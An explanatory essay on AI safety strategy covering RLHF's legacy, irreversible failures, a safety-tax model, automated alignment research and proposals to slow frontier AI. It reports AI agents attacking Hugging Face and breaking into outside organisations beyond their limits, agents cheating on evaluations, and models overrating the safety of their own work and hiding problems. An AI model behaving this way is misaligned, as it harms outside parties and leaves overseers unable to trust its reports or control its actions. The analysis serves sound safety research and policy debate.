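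Christiano gives several examples of how work on RLHF helps later safety research. Debate between AI systems, and other proposals for supervising models on tasks that people find hard to judge, need a reward learned from expensive human judgements, just as RLHF does. Building RLHF also teaches people how to turn a theory into a working system. He thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, lacks this experience when he dismisses plans as too complicated to work in practice. Some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters, and Christiano expects engineers could get them working in small steps. Finally, it is hard to interest other researchers in a problem that RLHF supposedly won't solve if nobody has tried it.

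Early safety research is useful to the extent that it still applies to later systems. Training with human feedback carried over well from Atari games to language models, but research on image recognition yielded no dependable defence against jailbreaks. Some preparations also become outdated quickly, as part of the LAB-Bench benchmark did within two months.

### When catching up is no longer safe

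Both arguments take for granted that people will survive a failure in good enough shape to study it. A third argument questions this:

1. Catching up works by trial and error, in which a system fails, people notice and then they repair it.
2. This is adequate only if the first failure leaves them able to make the repair.
3. A sufficiently capable system could do damage that nobody can undo.
4. A record of successful catching up with weaker systems therefore doesn't show that it will work with that one.

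In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies this reasoning to the attack on Hugging Face. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for their limits could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

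Good behaviour so far is also weak evidence of how later systems will behave under different conditions. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that models behaving well as chatbots or limited assistants is "very little evidence" about how they will behave with more independence and ability. After its own models broke into outside organisations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

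Every failure in the seven cases was recoverable, but those cases cover only five jumps. If each jump had carried a one-in-five risk of an irreversible failure, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of seeing none in five jumps. So the record could not rule out a serious risk even if future systems were no more dangerous than past ones.

The third argument doesn't establish when irreversible failures become likely, and Amodei's 6 to 12 months is a personal estimate. But the argument does explain why biology is such an important case. Anthropic added its biology safeguards before anyone had shown that a model helped novices in a laboratory, and preventing an irreversible harm would require acting in that order.

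### The safety tax

The safety tax is the amount of safety work, relative to capabilities work, that a developer must do to stay safe at a given level of capability. This amount may change as AI improves, because better AI systems, unlike better solar panels, can do research on their own technology. Each generation can therefore change how much safety work the next one needs and how quickly people can do it.

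A simple version of the model requires a developer to finish the safety work for each stage no later than the capability work. The staff it needs are then given by

safety staff / capability staff = (S / C) × (a_C / a_S)

where S and C are the amounts of safety and capability work the stage requires, and a_S and a_C are how many times AI speeds up each kind. The figures below are invented:

| AI compared with people | S / C | Speed-up of capability work | Speed-up of safety work | Share of staff needed on safety |
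|---|---|---|---|---|
| About as able | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Somewhat more able | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 60% |
| Far more able | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 17% |

In the middle stage the ratio is 0.5 × 6 / 2 = 1.5, or three people on safety for every two on capabilities. A company that always keeps 20% of its staff on safety has enough safety staff in the first and last stages. In the middle stage, it finishes only a sixth of the safety work by the time the capability work is done, so if the capability work takes two months, the safety work takes twelve.

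The company could do half of the middle stage's safety work in advance, which would cut the share it needs from 60% to 43%. If Christiano is right, it may be able to do much less than half. It could also move everyone to safety as soon as the capability work is finished, and complete both in four months. That assumes its capability researchers are equally good at safety work. A rival that didn't wait would also be two months ahead. If the tax in the middle stage is high, developers therefore need agreements with each other, which they would have to negotiate before they reach that stage.

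The tax might well rise and then fall in this way. Systems about as able as people would struggle to gain much power of their own, because AI companies control their computers and watch for signs of trouble. By the time AI is far more able than people, researchers and earlier systems may have worked out how to build it safely. Between these stages, capability research could speed up before safety research does, because a benchmark score shows immediately whether a change has worked, whereas good safety research may depend more on judgement about dangers nobody can yet test.

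This shape and the position of its peak are guesses. OpenAI took about eight weeks to connect its agents' early messages and internet access to a larger problem, so the low estimate of the tax at the first stage may be too optimistic. A new way of building AI could also make earlier safety methods obsolete and keep the tax high at the end.

### Handing safety research to AI

One proposal for the middle stage is to have AI systems do the safety research too. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Superalignment team set out in 2023 to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, argued that existing methods depend on people supervising AI, which people can't do reliably with systems much smarter than themselves. The team later collapsed, and Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic.

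Leike thinks people may only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, which he considers easier than aligning a system smarter than they are. That model would then work on aligning its successors. Researchers could prepare now by building the tests, monitors and checks they will need to judge its work.

It is hard to know when to trust safety research done by AI. Herd cites language models' tendency to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they are. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because they would lose reward for it. A model that trains its successor could pass on these habits, and the successor might be better at hiding them. People would need to make some progress on alignment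 before they could safely delegate the rest to AI.

#### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a test of a narrower version of this idea from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to mitigate ten failures in small models, including deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

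For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model into the one they were training.

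Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of its gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the results on n benchmarks. A method that closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest ones.

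The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

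The comparison favoured the agents because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. If the scores of 150 equally good methods had independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

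Anthropic's most striking comparison is on deception, where Claude closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure averages six researchers' proposals, while Claude's averages the final results of several runs. Anthropic says Claude's method performed 20% better than the best human proposal.

The methods may also have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly lowered the model's score on knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Because the tests were small, a method that lowered a score by less than about 11 points could avoid rejection. All ten reported methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

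A monitor found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap in a simulated audit. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

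#### Whether it helps safety more than capability

People had already built benchmarks for all ten failures, such as HarmBench for jailbreaks. This is good evidence for preparing early, since the agents would have had nothing to optimise without those tests. But the study can't show how agents would deal with a failure that nobody has learned to measure, and in the third argument one such failure could be enough.

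The same AI systems can also speed up capability research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that help build their successors can help alignment researchers as much. In the safety-tax model, speeding up both safety and capability work sixfold in the middle stage would reduce the share of staff needed on safety from 60% to 33%. Speeding up only capability work would raise the share to 75%.

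Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Their agents could try many ideas because each training run took half an hour. With one chip and 48 hours, an agent can complete at most 96 such runs, but it can't finish one that takes three days. The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack developed among many agents over days, so testing a remedy for it would probably take much longer than testing one for sycophancy.

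### Slowing down to gain time

If safety research can't speed up enough, developers could slow capability research instead. Amodei had been sceptical about stopping AI. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he called progress in the underlying technology inexorable, though he thought people could steer it. By September 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its own successors had persuaded him that companies should slow down.

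Amodei's argument relies on the same premise as Christiano's. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers could learn little from them about those risks. He considers current models a rich source of evidence. If a slowdown gave researchers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for better operations, alignment, more testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

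Two extra years would have been enough time for the first study in each of the seven cases, and for OpenAI to make human feedback the default. It would not have been enough for Anthropic's classifiers, which came after 30 months, or for a reliable defence against jailbreaks. Researchers may underestimate how long their projects will take. If they were as optimistic as Christiano was about RLHF on language models, a programme planned for one year would take two and a half.

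Amodei proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported a slower pace, while the investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

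On 30 November, Amodei added a proposal that addresses the objection to automated research. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend it. In the invented example, the wait would remove the sixfold speed-up of capability work and leave the doubling of safety work, so 20% of staff on safety would be enough during that period. But the safety work would still take twelve months, and a 90-day wait would cover only a quarter of that.

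#### Objections

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, objects to letting companies supervise themselves. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions come first, since every proposal benefits Anthropic and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires them and the government can impose large fines. He also expects evaluators to seek jobs at the companies they assess, because those companies pay much more.

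Amodei's November essay partly answers Karpf's worry that the industry will write its own rules. Diario TI reports that Amodei now considers self-regulation insufficient and wants regulators to be able to block training, internal use or release. The worry still applies, though, because a chief executive drafted these rules.

Governments may not cooperate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development. A company that slows down alone gains time to study its own models but doesn't delay dangerous ones elsewhere.

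Musk expects research to continue even if companies release fewer models, and he thinks they could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

A delay may also make investment rise more abruptly afterwards, as Christiano warned. He preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because there would be less room for a sudden increase in spending. This is a stronger objection to the pause proposed in 2023 than to one in 2026. By his own argument, time is more valuable when researchers have systems close to posing a risk, so a late slowdown could be worthwhile even if developers later made up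 part of the delay.

Other critics think slowing down is not enough. US Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. How much an extra year would help depends heavily on that assumption. If researchers already know roughly what to do, a year of careful work could prevent many failures, but if alignment needs new science, as David Robinson said when he left OpenAI, nobody can say how many years would be enough.
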